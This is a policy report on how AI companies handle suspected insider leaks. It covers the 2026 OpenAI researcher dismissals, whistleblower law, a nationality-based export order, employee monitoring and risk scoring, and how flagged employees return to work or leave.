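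Much of the evidence is not public. OpenAI hasn't identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, nor has it published the rules it says they broke. It hasn't claimed in its published statements that they were The Information's source. Greenblatt, whom investigators named to Balesni as the suspected leaker, denies passing confidential information to reporters. Both sides could be telling the truth about much of this. A researcher may honestly believe he removed every secret from a document, even though a colleague who knows the model's design can still recognise one.

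In a letter on 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI some of the right questions: what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They wanted answers by 13 November, and any that OpenAI sent don't appear to be public. Casar is not neutral, since he said on the day the news broke that it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers (Common Dreams, *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*).

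California sued OpenAI over unsafe testing on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) doesn't mention the dismissals, although the case could bring internal messages about safety into court. No lawsuit by the three researchers or settlement with them appears to have become public by early December.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

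OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent board members a memo about the company's weak security. It accused him of leaking. He says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

He gave a fuller account that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had removed sensitive details from the document, that colleagues often shared such drafts for comment, and that OpenAI had already given him a warning for taking his memo to the board. He also said the company told him that, without the memo, it would have given him a warning for the leak instead of dismissing him. thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, adds that he had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, and cautions that all this is one side of the story. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that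 the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

If Aschenbrenner is right, the company retaliated through the penalty it chose. He admits sending the document, so a reviewer who asked only whether he had shared it would have found against him without examining his claim of retaliation. The reviewer also has to ask what penalty, if any, someone who had never written to the board would have received for the same act.

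In a commentary on the 2026 dismissals, thezvi observes that telling Aschenbrenner exactly what he had done wrong made OpenAI look worse. Unfortunately, employers may conclude from this that they should give fewer reasons for a dismissal, and their lawyers may well advise that anyway.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect certain people who report certain things to certain recipients. Even a sensible report may have no protection if it doesn't meet all three conditions.

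| Rule | Who is protected | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Staff of advanced AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody at the company with authority over them or over the problem |
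| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | A company channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases |
| PPD-19 and 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) | Federal employees who need access to secrets | Illegality, gross mismanagement, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | The head of the agency, an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, among others |
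| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Dangers to the public, breaches of federal law, or security lapses that could let somebody steal AI technology | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or somebody at the company who can act |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A safety researcher's concern that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon could meet this definition. An ordinary engineer who notices the same danger is not a covered employee under the act, though California's general whistleblower law may give her some protection. The largest developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally, with monthly updates.

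An outside evaluator such as METR is not on SB 53's list of recipients, so sending it a document is not clearly protected, even when the document describes a real danger. However, the OpenAI researchers had also raised concerns inside the company, and SB 53 can protect internal reports. If OpenAI fired them partly for what they told an executive, the firing might be illegal even if they had separately shared something they shouldn't have. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The researchers might struggle to show that their report was protected, since a concern about designs that companies could adopt in future may not count as a specific and substantial danger.

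The European directive also shifts the burden of proof. If someone reports a breach and then suffers harm at work, the employer must show that it acted for other reasons. A company with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. These rules probably don't cover someone employed in San Francisco, but they may cover a colleague in Dublin or Paris.

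The rules on security clearances are relevant to AI companies because they treat loss of access as a possible punishment. President Obama issued the directive known as PPD-19 in 2012, and Congress wrote similar protection into law two years later. An agency may not suspend or revoke a clearance to punish a lawful disclosure, and an employee who loses the agency's own review can ask for another by a panel of three inspectors general. But under the statute, an agency needs to show only that it would more likely than not have taken the same action without the disclosure, and reviewers must give "utmost deference" to its assessment of the threat. This standard is far easier for an employer to meet than the Californian test. These rules don't cover access to a private company's model weights, but a company could write into its own rules that an interim restriction must never be a reprisal, without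 requiring reviewers to defer to its assessment of the threat.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It appears not to have become law, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The bill would help staff with access to model weights more than SB 53 does, because it expressly covers warnings that somebody could steal AI technology. A security engineer who reported that weights were badly guarded wouldn't have to prove that a theft would lead to a catastrophe.

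Even the bill doesn't list outside evaluators. AI company staff noticed this gap in June 2024. In the "Right to Warn" letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints, they asked companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI said that summer that its policy protected reports to any government agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024), but that still leaves out outside evaluators.

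A California court may soon have to examine a similar dispute. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer sued the company, alleging that it fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The case will depend on evidence about motive that outsiders rarely see.

### Tests for a fair reviewer

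A reviewer with access to the company's records can tell a leak from a safety warning better than outsiders can. The reviewer can check whether the sharing was authorised, what it disclosed, how the company treats other people who do the same thing, when the inquiry began and who started it.

Authorisation includes established practice as well as written permission, because a company can't fairly punish staff for something its managers had earlier encouraged. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about the proposal. Korbak's job was to work with METR, which had hired Greenblatt. Both men seem to have had good reason to contact him, so the dispute is about the channel they used and what they told him. OpenAI says it hadn't approved Signal. The researchers say in their letter that the company was still working out its policies during the investigation. A reviewer would read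 the permissions and find out whether anybody had told the two men which app to use.

The most important question is what they disclosed, and this is also what the public knows least about. The reviewer could compare the version of the proposal that Balesni sent with the original, then list each technical detail in The Information's article and check who knew it on 1 September. If Balesni never knew one of the details, he couldn't have been the source for it.

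Disappearing messages prove little by themselves. Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that Silicon Valley considers them basic good practice. Suppose that 90 per cent of leakers use them, and so do 60 per cent of innocent staff with outside contacts. A leaker is then only one and a half times as likely to use them. If ten people could have leaked the information, finding disappearing messages on one person's phone raises the chance that he did it from 10 per cent to about 14 per cent. The deleted messages might equally have cleared him, which is a good reason to require a channel that keeps records. (Whether a company should be looking at private phones at all is a separate question.)

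To judge whether the company treated staff equally, a reviewer needs to compare the three researchers with the other people investigators questioned, rather than with all employees. All three had been outspoken about safety, which looks suspicious when they are compared with the whole company. If one employee in ten is an open critic, three people picked at random would all be critics only once in 1,000 times. But OpenAI was investigating contacts with a particular safety researcher. If eight in ten of the people who talk to him are critics, an unbiased inquiry would pick three critics about half the time. The case for retaliation would be much stronger if some of the others questioned had also used Signal, had never criticised the company and kept their jobs.

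Wang's case should instead be compared with those of other staff who have opened an email by mistake and reported it. In its statement, OpenAI promises to be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith. If Wang's account is complete, her dismissal is hard to reconcile with that promise, but OpenAI says there was more to the case.

The timing somewhat favours OpenAI. The researchers had been critical for months, but the inquiry followed an article that seemed to reveal a secret design, so the company had an obvious reason to look for a leak whatever it thought of them. Still, an inquiry that starts for a good reason can spread to unrelated matters if investigators can't prove their first suspicion, so the reviewer should find out when each accusation was added to the file. Wang's email had no evident connection to The Information's article, although she says she opened the email in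 September, so it couldn't have come up much earlier.

The reviewer should know who opened the inquiry and who chose the penalty. An OpenAI official announced the leak investigation to staff, and a security team carried it out. Korbak says the company's head of safety told him that OpenAI no longer trusted him. It isn't public who made the decision. Korbak had argued that METR needed more access, while managers wanted to protect the company's intellectual property. Anyone who had opposed him in that argument should have stayed out of his case.

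From the public facts, OpenAI appears to have been looking for a real leak, which makes it less likely that the whole inquiry was a pretext. Those facts don't show that any of the three researchers was responsible, or that dismissal was a fair penalty. Unless OpenAI has much stronger evidence than it has described, there were better options, such as restricting the researchers' access while keeping them on full pay and giving each of them a written accusation to answer.

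### The employer's case

A company can't treat criticism as a defence against a charge of leaking. If filing a safety concern protected people from investigation, a thief could file one before copying anything. A sincere motive doesn't reduce the damage either, because a rival can use a secret design whether the source wanted money or a safer industry. The person sharing may also misjudge the risk, since a sentence that seems harmless can confirm what a rival already suspected.

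Like OpenAI, Anthropic protects its designs from evaluators. It recently agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and internal tools, and told employees to share information with them, but it excluded model architectures because of the high risk of leaks. OpenAI was worried about similar information. The two companies may differ mainly in how clearly they told their staff what they could share.

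An employer may also have fair reasons to say little in public. Describing a leak could reveal the secret again, and publishing accusations can harm the person accused. Even thezvi, who is sceptical of OpenAI, accepts that it may have good reasons it can't share. But this doesn't justify withholding those reasons from the employee, who already knows what was in her own messages. The company can also show the evidence to an independent reviewer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

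A company has to weigh these arguments against the value of the warnings it may lose. The researchers say former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, although the researchers can't be neutral about this. Suppose that staff give 20 serious warnings a year and that each has a 5 per cent chance of preventing an incident that would cost $50 million. A dismissal that deters a quarter of those warnings for a year then has an expected cost of $12.5 million. That could be worth paying to remove someone who leaked a valuable design, but it is a lot to pay to punish someone for using the wrong messaging app.

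### Safeguards

The company should file an employee's safety concern separately from any security flag about her. The concern should go up the escalation ladder described earlier, and somebody has to answer it even if she turns out to be a leaker, because she may still be right that a model is dangerous. Security investigators should see the concern only if it bears on what she did. For example, a panel that hadn't seen Aschenbrenner's memo couldn't have increased his penalty because of it.

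Separate files would have worked less well for Korbak. His messages to METR's investigators were both the conduct in question and part of his safety work, so nobody could judge them without understanding both. Investigators also can't forget that a colleague criticises the company on social media. The panel could partly correct for this by choosing the penalty from a description with the names removed, alongside two or three similar past cases, though in a small team everyone will guess who it is.

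Review by the outside adjudicator is therefore the more important safeguard. The adjudicator should see both files before the company's dismissal of anyone who has raised a safety or security concern in the past year takes effect. The company should have to show, to the standard in SB 53, that it would have dismissed a person with no such history. An interim restriction would still start immediately and on the same evidence as for anyone else, so a thief who filed a concern first would gain only about two more weeks of pay, or around $40,000 for an engineer who costs $1 million a year.

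This reviewer has limits too. Many staff may have raised a concern in the past year (the fired researchers say nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition for an industry-wide slowdown). A company could also avoid the rule by reassigning a critic to dull work instead of firing her, so the reviewer should hear complaints about lasting restrictions and reassignments as well.

The third safeguard is a written rule on sharing with outside evaluators, which the three researchers asked for in their letter. It might look like this:

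| Information | Rule for sharing it with an approved evaluator |
|---|---|
| Test results, incident records and safety concerns | Staff may share it through a channel that keeps records |
| Unpublished proposals and plans | A second person checks the exact version within two working days |
| Model designs | The security lead approves it in writing, and the evaluator reads it on the company's own systems |
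| Model weights | No copies leave the company |
| Anything in a legally protected report to a public authority | No approval needed |

Under this rule, the company would have a copy of exactly what Balesni sent and the name of whoever checked it. Korbak would have known whether he could use Signal. If he had used it after being clearly told not to, the company could have disciplined him for that without accusing him of a leak. Aschenbrenner's three readers would have been outside the rule unless the company had approved them as evaluators, so he would have needed separate permission. The rule would not have helped Wang, whose trouble began when nobody acted on her request to remove an old permission. A deadline of one working day for such requests would have prevented it.

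A company can also use the approval process to hide bad news. METR has said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share from a recent pilot, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s reconstruction. Some of those redactions may have protected real secrets, but outsiders can't check. The person who approves sharing should be allowed to refuse only to protect a specific secret, and should write down which one. If an employee believes that a refusal hides a danger, she should be able to appeal to the board committee within days, so that she doesn't have to decide alone whether to break the rule.

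## How far may a company use nationality, private data and automated scores?

A company investigating a flagged engineer can look up her nationality, ask to see the messages on her phone and run software that scores her behaviour. Each may help, but the law limits their use, and the limits depend on where she works. Nationality is the most disputed of the three, because in June 2026 the US government ordered an AI company to restrict access on that basis.

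### The June 2026 order

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter required a licence before any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, could access two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for all of them.

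Nobody had raised a concern about these employees. The order followed a report that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces that report to a researcher at Amazon. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026).

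A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The order therefore applied to foreign staff for 14 days for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5, about as long as the interim restriction suggested earlier for a flagged engineer.

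The order's legal basis is doubtful. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. But the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so a company that gets one can hardly keep its foreign staff logged in while a court decides, though it can obey the order and still sue.

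A company can also prepare for such an order by having its export lawyers keep an up-to-date list of which staff count as foreign persons. Administrators can then carry out the order in minutes and reverse it just as quickly. Managers and security investigators don't need to see the list.

### Who counts as a foreign person

US export rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum are not foreign persons under these rules. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused over the hidden recorder, is a Saudi citizen and a US permanent resident, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. An order like the one in June would therefore not have restricted his access.

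If a job involves controlled technology, the company may have to apply for a licence for each foreign employee and keep that person off the work until it gets an answer. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that nationals of some partner countries can receive certain technology without a licence, but that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the separate arms-export rules, the policy is to refuse licences to share weapons data with Chinese nationals. A company may therefore have to keep a Chinese researcher out of tests that try to extract weapons information from a model, even if she can use the model for everything else.

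It is less clear whether weights need a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes a control the Commerce Department created in January 2025 for unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In November 2026 the department issued a rule rescinding the framework that contained this control. The rule takes effect when it is officially published, which had not happened by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company should get current written advice on this before giving a foreign employee access to weights or removing that access.

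### Where discrimination law sets the limit

Two federal statutes restrict what an employer can do beyond such orders. The first, 8 U.S.C. 1324b, forbids discrimination by citizenship status in hiring, recruiting and firing. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. The second, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, forbids discrimination by national origin. It protects visa holders too, and covers job conditions such as assignments as well as hiring and firing.

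Both statutes have security exceptions. Section 1324b permits distinctions by citizenship that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. Title VII has an exception for jobs that fall under a national security programme based on a statute or executive order. So Anthropic could restrict its foreign staff while the June order applied, but it couldn't have used the order to restrict permanent residents or US citizens born in China, or to keep anyone out after 30 June.

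Employers can get into legal trouble by being too cautious about foreign staff. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks discriminated against non-citizens, partly by demanding foreign passports from permanent residents. An AI company that kept all Chinese engineers away from its weights on its own initiative would take a similar risk under Title VII.

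### The case for restricting by nationality

Several Trump administration officials see AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a security vulnerability, Mint reports. The best argument for their view is that a government can pressure even a loyal engineer by threatening her parents if they live within its reach, and that an American employer can't easily check what she did before she emigrated. A rule based on nationality is also quick to apply.

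Suppose that 500 of a company's 5,000 staff are Chinese nationals, and that two of its five real threats are among them. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. A Chinese employee would have a 0.4 per cent chance of being a threat, six times the chance for other staff. In the earlier example, a 0.2 per cent chance was enough to justify a short restriction, so the formula seems to support restricting all 500.

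But a short restriction does little harm because an inquiry can end it. An inquiry can't end a restriction based on Chinese nationality, so that restriction would last as long as the job and harm each innocent person about as much as dismissal, which the earlier example valued at $5 million. If excluding a real threat were certain to prevent a $1 billion theft, the threshold for exclusion would be about 0.5 per cent, slightly above the engineers' 0.4 per cent. If the theft would cost $2 billion, the threshold falls to 0.25 per cent and the calculation favours excluding them.

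The arithmetic therefore doesn't settle the question. The case against exclusion is that it leaves three of the five threats in place, while the controls on all staff described earlier would hinder all five. The company would also lose many of its best people. Just Security quotes estimates that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, and that 38 per cent of the authors at leading AI conferences took their first degree in China.

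### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department focused on one country in its China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and was meant to stop economic espionage. Its successes included the conviction of a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft-engine designs, but many other cases involved academics who had allegedly failed to disclose links to China. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review found that nearly 90 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage, and that only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Some of the other cases were still open, so the conviction figure doesn't show how many people were wrongly accused.

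Two of the cases show that the harm such a mistake does to an employee depends heavily on the employer. The University of Tennessee fired Anming Hu, an engineering professor, after his arrest. A judge acquitted him in September 2021, and the university later gave him his job back. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) kept another accused professor, Gang Chen, on paid leave and paid for his lawyers. Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022. MIT had no more proof of innocence than Tennessee did, but paid leave is much easier to undo than a firing.

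When the Justice Department ended the China Initiative, it denied that bias had driven its decisions. But it accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression that it required less to investigate or prosecute people with ties to China. A company that reviews "our Chinese staff" would give a similar impression and discourage those employees from reporting approaches by Chinese recruiters.

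### Vetting people one at a time

Just Security proposes that companies base the depth of vetting on what a person can access. Most staff would need only a check of their legal status and of government lists. Anyone who queries unreleased models or tests them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about regular travel, foreign business ties and contact with foreign officials. The few who can move weights or switch off safeguards would face a more thorough review that continues after they start.

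Reviewing people individually is fairer than banning a nationality, but it can amount to a ban if the reviewer counts ordinary family life against them. An engineer from Shanghai will have relatives there and fly home to see them. The reviewer should look for something that most people with her background don't have, such as an undisclosed payment from a state-owned firm. Everyone in the same job should answer the same questions, since people born in the US also spy for other countries, as the Chicago-born FBI agent Robert Hanssen did.

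The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued a week before the order to Anthropic, told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies by 3 October. The government's help may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum doesn't specify whom the government would vet, what standard it would apply or how a person could respond to an unfavourable result.

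Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation. That protects sources, but the company should treat the recommendation like any other secret evidence, as a reason to search its own logs and not as a finding.

In California, an employer that orders a background report from an outside firm, such as a private investigator, normally has to tell the employee, get her written permission and let her ask for a copy. One counterintelligence specialist told the Senate that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence. The law relaxes the permission requirement when the employer already suspects the employee of misconduct, so it hinders routine vetting more than the investigation of a specific concern.

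### Work systems and private phones

A US employer may monitor almost everything on its own laptops, networks and chat systems if it has told staff that it does. California's privacy law requires the company to give notice of what it collects and why, and to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. The company may read a log showing that a file went to an engineer's private cloud account, but it may not read the contents of the account, even if she left the password saved on her work laptop. An investigator who opens the account may break federal law.

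California generally forbids employers to ask for an employee's personal accounts and messages. The exception is material that the employer reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct, which it may use only for that investigation. OpenAI's requests to unlock phones during its leak inquiry may have fallen under this exception, depending on what investigators asked to see and why.

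A company should ask for much less than the whole phone, which may contain a colleague's confidences, medical letters or a draft complaint to a regulator. If it wants to know whether Ruth, the fictional engineer, discussed the missing files with a supplier, it can ask for her messages with that supplier from the week of the transfer. An outside lawyer can review them with her and pass on only what is relevant. If she refuses, the panel should treat that as it would any other refusal to answer, and base its decision on the records.

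The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a company to have a legal ground for each use of personal data. An employee's consent rarely counts as one because she can't freely refuse her employer.

| Question | United States, mainly California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company have to announce monitoring? | Yes in California; other states vary | Yes, with its purpose; secret monitoring needs exceptional grounds |
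| Does it have to be proportionate? | Yes in California; most states have no general rule | Yes, and the company must consider milder methods |
| May it ask about health? | Only for a reason related to the job, and it must store the answers separately | Only under a listed exception |
| May software decide alone? | Not on discipline or dismissal, from July 2027 | Generally not, if the effect on the person is serious |

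In Europe, a general warning may not be enough to justify monitoring staff messages. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer, lost his job after his employer read private messages he had sent from a work account. He knew the company banned personal use, but in 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for him because the Romanian courts hadn't established whether he knew how far the monitoring went, or whether something less intrusive would have worked. Some countries add further steps, such as Germany, where a works council elected by the staff usually has to agree to monitoring software.

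Companies should take particular care with health information, because a concern about an employee's personal crisis can lead to questions about their health. Federal regulations provide for the medical checks in the nuclear Human Reliability Program. AI companies have no such regulation to rely on, so they should ask whether an engineer can work safely, not what her diagnosis is.

### How a risk score works

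Much monitoring software condenses an employee's behaviour into a single number. The usual method has four steps:

1. The software learns what is normal for her, such as her working hours, the systems she opens and how much data she moves.
2. It compares each new day with her own past and with colleagues in similar jobs.
3. It gives points for each difference, with more points for those the designers consider dangerous, and adds them up.
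4. It alerts an analyst when the total passes a threshold. Old points usually fade after some weeks.

An automated system might give Ruth 40 points for copying files to a new address, 10 for working at midnight and 30 for giving notice. Her total of 80 would exceed a threshold of 70, even though she had done nothing forbidden.

Checking many things at once produces many false alarms. Suppose software tracks 50 kinds of behaviour and flags the most unusual 1 per cent of days for each. If the measures are independent, a harmless employee will be flagged on at least one of them on about 40 per cent of days. Requiring three flags on the same day reduces that to 1.4 per cent, which is still about 70 people a day at a company of 5,000. Real measures often share a cause, like the two alerts before a deadline in the earlier example, so harmless employees will trigger three flags at once more often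 than this.

Automated scores can also rise when someone's behavior changes for harmless reasons. An engineer who joins a new team or returns from parental leave will look unusual for weeks. A thief, meanwhile, can increase his transfers slowly enough that the software comes to treat them as normal. Companies have seen few real thefts, so the number of points given for each behavior mostly reflects the designers' guesses. Some of those guesses can make nationality affect the score indirectly, for example if the software adds points for flights to China or for calls at hours when relatives in Asia are awake.

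Security programmes look for disgruntled staff, and a vendor might offer to find them by scoring the tone of their messages. California will restrict this from 1 January 2027, when a law known as AB 1883 will forbid employers to use AI surveillance tools to infer emotions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The law has a safety exception of uncertain scope.

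### California's law on automated dismissal

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027 (text reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). Under the act, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the output, and the employer can't use any output that person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that software was the main basis for the decision, and she can ask for a description of her own data used in making it.

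The review may offer less protection than it seems to, because the reviewer is allowed to use the same data that produced the score. If someone else used Ruth's account, a reviewer who checks the logs will confirm the alert and still suspect the wrong person. A useful review needs evidence the software didn't have, such as door records or Ruth's explanation.

National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the act doesn't define "primarily relies". In a dispute, once an employer is proven to have used an automated system, it has to show that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The penalty is only $500 per violation, but public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

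The act probably doesn't cover an interim suspension of access. It never mentions access to systems, and it excludes "identity and access management tools" from its definition of an automated system. That exclusion should cover the software that switches off a permission, but perhaps not a separate risk score that triggers it. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that lawmakers removed "deactivation" from the decisions the bill covered. This is weak evidence that the act excludes suspensions of staff access, since the word usually refers to an app locking out drivers and couriers.

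Much depends on whether a suspension is "disciplinary", a term the act also leaves undefined. Suspending Ruth for two weeks on full pay without a finding looks like a precaution. A suspension that stops her pay, lasts for months or goes on her record looks like discipline, whatever the company calls it. No court can have ruled on this yet. The act exempts national security work only where a federal statute, regulation or binding contract makes the system necessary, so a company's own wish to protect its weights isn't enough.

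Two of the act's bans apply even if the employer disciplines no one. An employer may not use an automated system to infer characteristics such as national origin or a medical condition, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and act against them for it. A risk score that rises when an engineer files a protected safety complaint could break the second ban even if she keeps her job. The state privacy agency's separate rules on automated decisions still apply.

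### Sorting the decisions

A company can sort most of these decisions before it has a case.

| When it can decide | Decisions |
|---|---|
| At once | Stop a transfer of weights, pause an account or an AI agent, and save logs from the company's own systems |
| After a named person writes down a reason | Continue a restriction that software started, treat a foreign tie as relevant, or discipline somebody after an alert |
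| After legal advice for the country where the person works | Restrict access by citizenship, ask for private messages, ask about health, monitor somebody secretly, or order an outside background report |

A binding export order is the exception to the last row, since the company may have only hours to comply. Its lawyers should therefore write down in advance the rules for each country where it has staff with access to the weights. When a transfer starts in San Francisco at six on a Friday evening, it is two in the morning in Dublin, and the person on duty needs to already know what the company may do to an Irish engineer's account.

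## How does a case end: return, reassignment or departure?

Once the panel has decided, a flagged employee returns to her old work, moves to a role without access to the weights, or leaves the company. All three outcomes carry some risk. An engineer who was harmless when a colleague flagged her may be angry by the time the company clears her, and one who resigns may have a few days to take files to her next job.

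### How a badly handled case can create a threat

Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe how a troubled employee can become a dangerous one. Their "critical path" has four elements, which tend to appear in this order:

1. **Predispositions** that the person brings to the job, such as a drinking problem, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group.
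2. **Stressors**, such as a death in the family, debt or a poor performance review.
3. **Concerning behaviour** at work, such as quarrels, unreported travel or security violations.
4. **A poor response** from the organisation, which may ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or dismiss the person abruptly.

The risk grows as these accumulate. Very few employees ever show all four, and a good response can take someone off the path.

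Shaw and Sellers illustrate the path with three Americans: Benedict Arnold, the general who went over to the British in 1780; Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010; and Aaron Alexis, who attacked the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. Manning's case is the most useful for an AI company because, after a violent episode and a demotion, and with her discharge already planned, the Army took away her weapon but left her access to secret files.

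The article also draws on studies that, like the British one described earlier, cover only offenders and so can't show how likely someone with a given history is to offend. In one of them, 92 per cent of insiders had suffered at least one setback at work before they gave a foreign government controlled or classified information. If three-quarters of their harmless colleagues had a similar setback over the same period, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. Dismissed employees committed more than 80 per cent of the sabotage of critical infrastructure computer systems that the article cites. If 10,000 people were dismissed from such jobs and 40 of them attacked their old employer, while ten other people carried out similar attacks, dismissed staff would account for 80 per cent of the attacks even though only 0.4 per cent of dismissed staff had attacked anyone.

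The fourth element is also weak because both ignoring an employee and dismissing her abruptly count as a poor response. Almost anything a company did before an attack will therefore look like a mistake afterwards. Shaw and Sellers accept that the field's ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established".

A company therefore shouldn't use the model to decide who is a threat, but it can use the model to check its own behaviour. One company dismissed its chief information officer for spying on executives' messages, and he hacked the company several years later. He said security staff had humiliated him during their investigation. This is weak evidence, because he had an obvious reason to blame somebody else, but treating someone decently takes perhaps an hour of a manager's time. If a humiliating dismissal raised the chance of a $10 million attack from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent, it would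 add $40,000 to the expected cost of each such dismissal.

The same reasoning supports what specialists call positive incentives, such as fair treatment and help with personal problems, which aim to give staff less reason to do harm. It is hard to test whether they prevent thefts. A survey might find that employees who feel supported break fewer rules, but that may only be because contented people are more careful. Thefts are too rare for a company to measure the effect directly. A company that suffered one every ten years would need many decades to notice that its new policy had halved the number. Fair treatment is worth having for other reasons, but a company shouldn't relax its controls on the weights because a staff survey went well.

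### Returning to work

If the supplier finds the two missing files from Ruth's case on its server, and they are harmless test data like the other three, the company should close the case with a letter to her. The letter should say that "the five files were test data sent to a supplier", because "we found no evidence of wrongdoing" would leave readers wondering whether there is evidence the company missed. It should also list the access she gets back, any extra monitoring and its end date, and what stays on file.

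Since the inquiry found a harmless explanation, the administrator should restore in one step all the access Ruth still needs. Restoring it in stages would suggest that the company still has doubts.

When the flag is unproven, meaning that investigators found neither proof nor a harmless explanation, it makes sense to restore access in stages. The engineer could first get back her ordinary systems and the copy-resistant interface, then direct access to the weights with a second person approving each action, and finally normal access. In the earlier example, one inquiry that found nothing left a 0.8 per cent chance that the engineer was a threat. Unsupervised access would then carry an expected loss of $800,000. If the second approver would stop nine out of ten attempts, the expected loss falls to $80,000, less than the $200,000 cost of keeping her out for another two weeks. She can work under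 this supervision while a second investigator checks the case.

Any extra monitoring should end after about 90 days. Suppose a real threat would have a 30 per cent chance of doing something detectable in that time. Ninety quiet days would then lower the chance that the engineer is a threat only from 0.8 to about 0.6 per cent. Monitoring may protect the weights while it lasts, but it provides very little evidence of innocence, so a company that waits for proof will never end it. Because a thief could wait for the monitoring to end, the ordinary controls on all staff have to be good enough to prevent a theft afterwards.

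Repairing Ruth's reputation is harder. The company can use the list of people who knew about the inquiry to tell each of them how it ended. A general announcement would reveal the accusation to many colleagues who had never heard of it, so Ruth should decide whether the company makes one and approve the wording. Her manager should leave the weeks of restriction out of her performance review, and the company should pay her legal costs and any bonus she missed.

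### Cleared but not trusted

Some colleagues may keep suspecting Ruth after the company clears her. They might leave her out of meetings, or take two days to approve a request they would approve in ten minutes for anyone else.

If colleagues are reluctant to work with an employee whose access has been restored, her manager should first find out whether they know something new about the case. Anyone who does should tell the security team, which can reopen it. A colleague who is only uneasy has no right to decide her access again, and quietly refusing to work with her amounts to doing that. If the system chooses approvers at random and the company measures how long each request waits for approval, the manager can see whether people are treating her differently.

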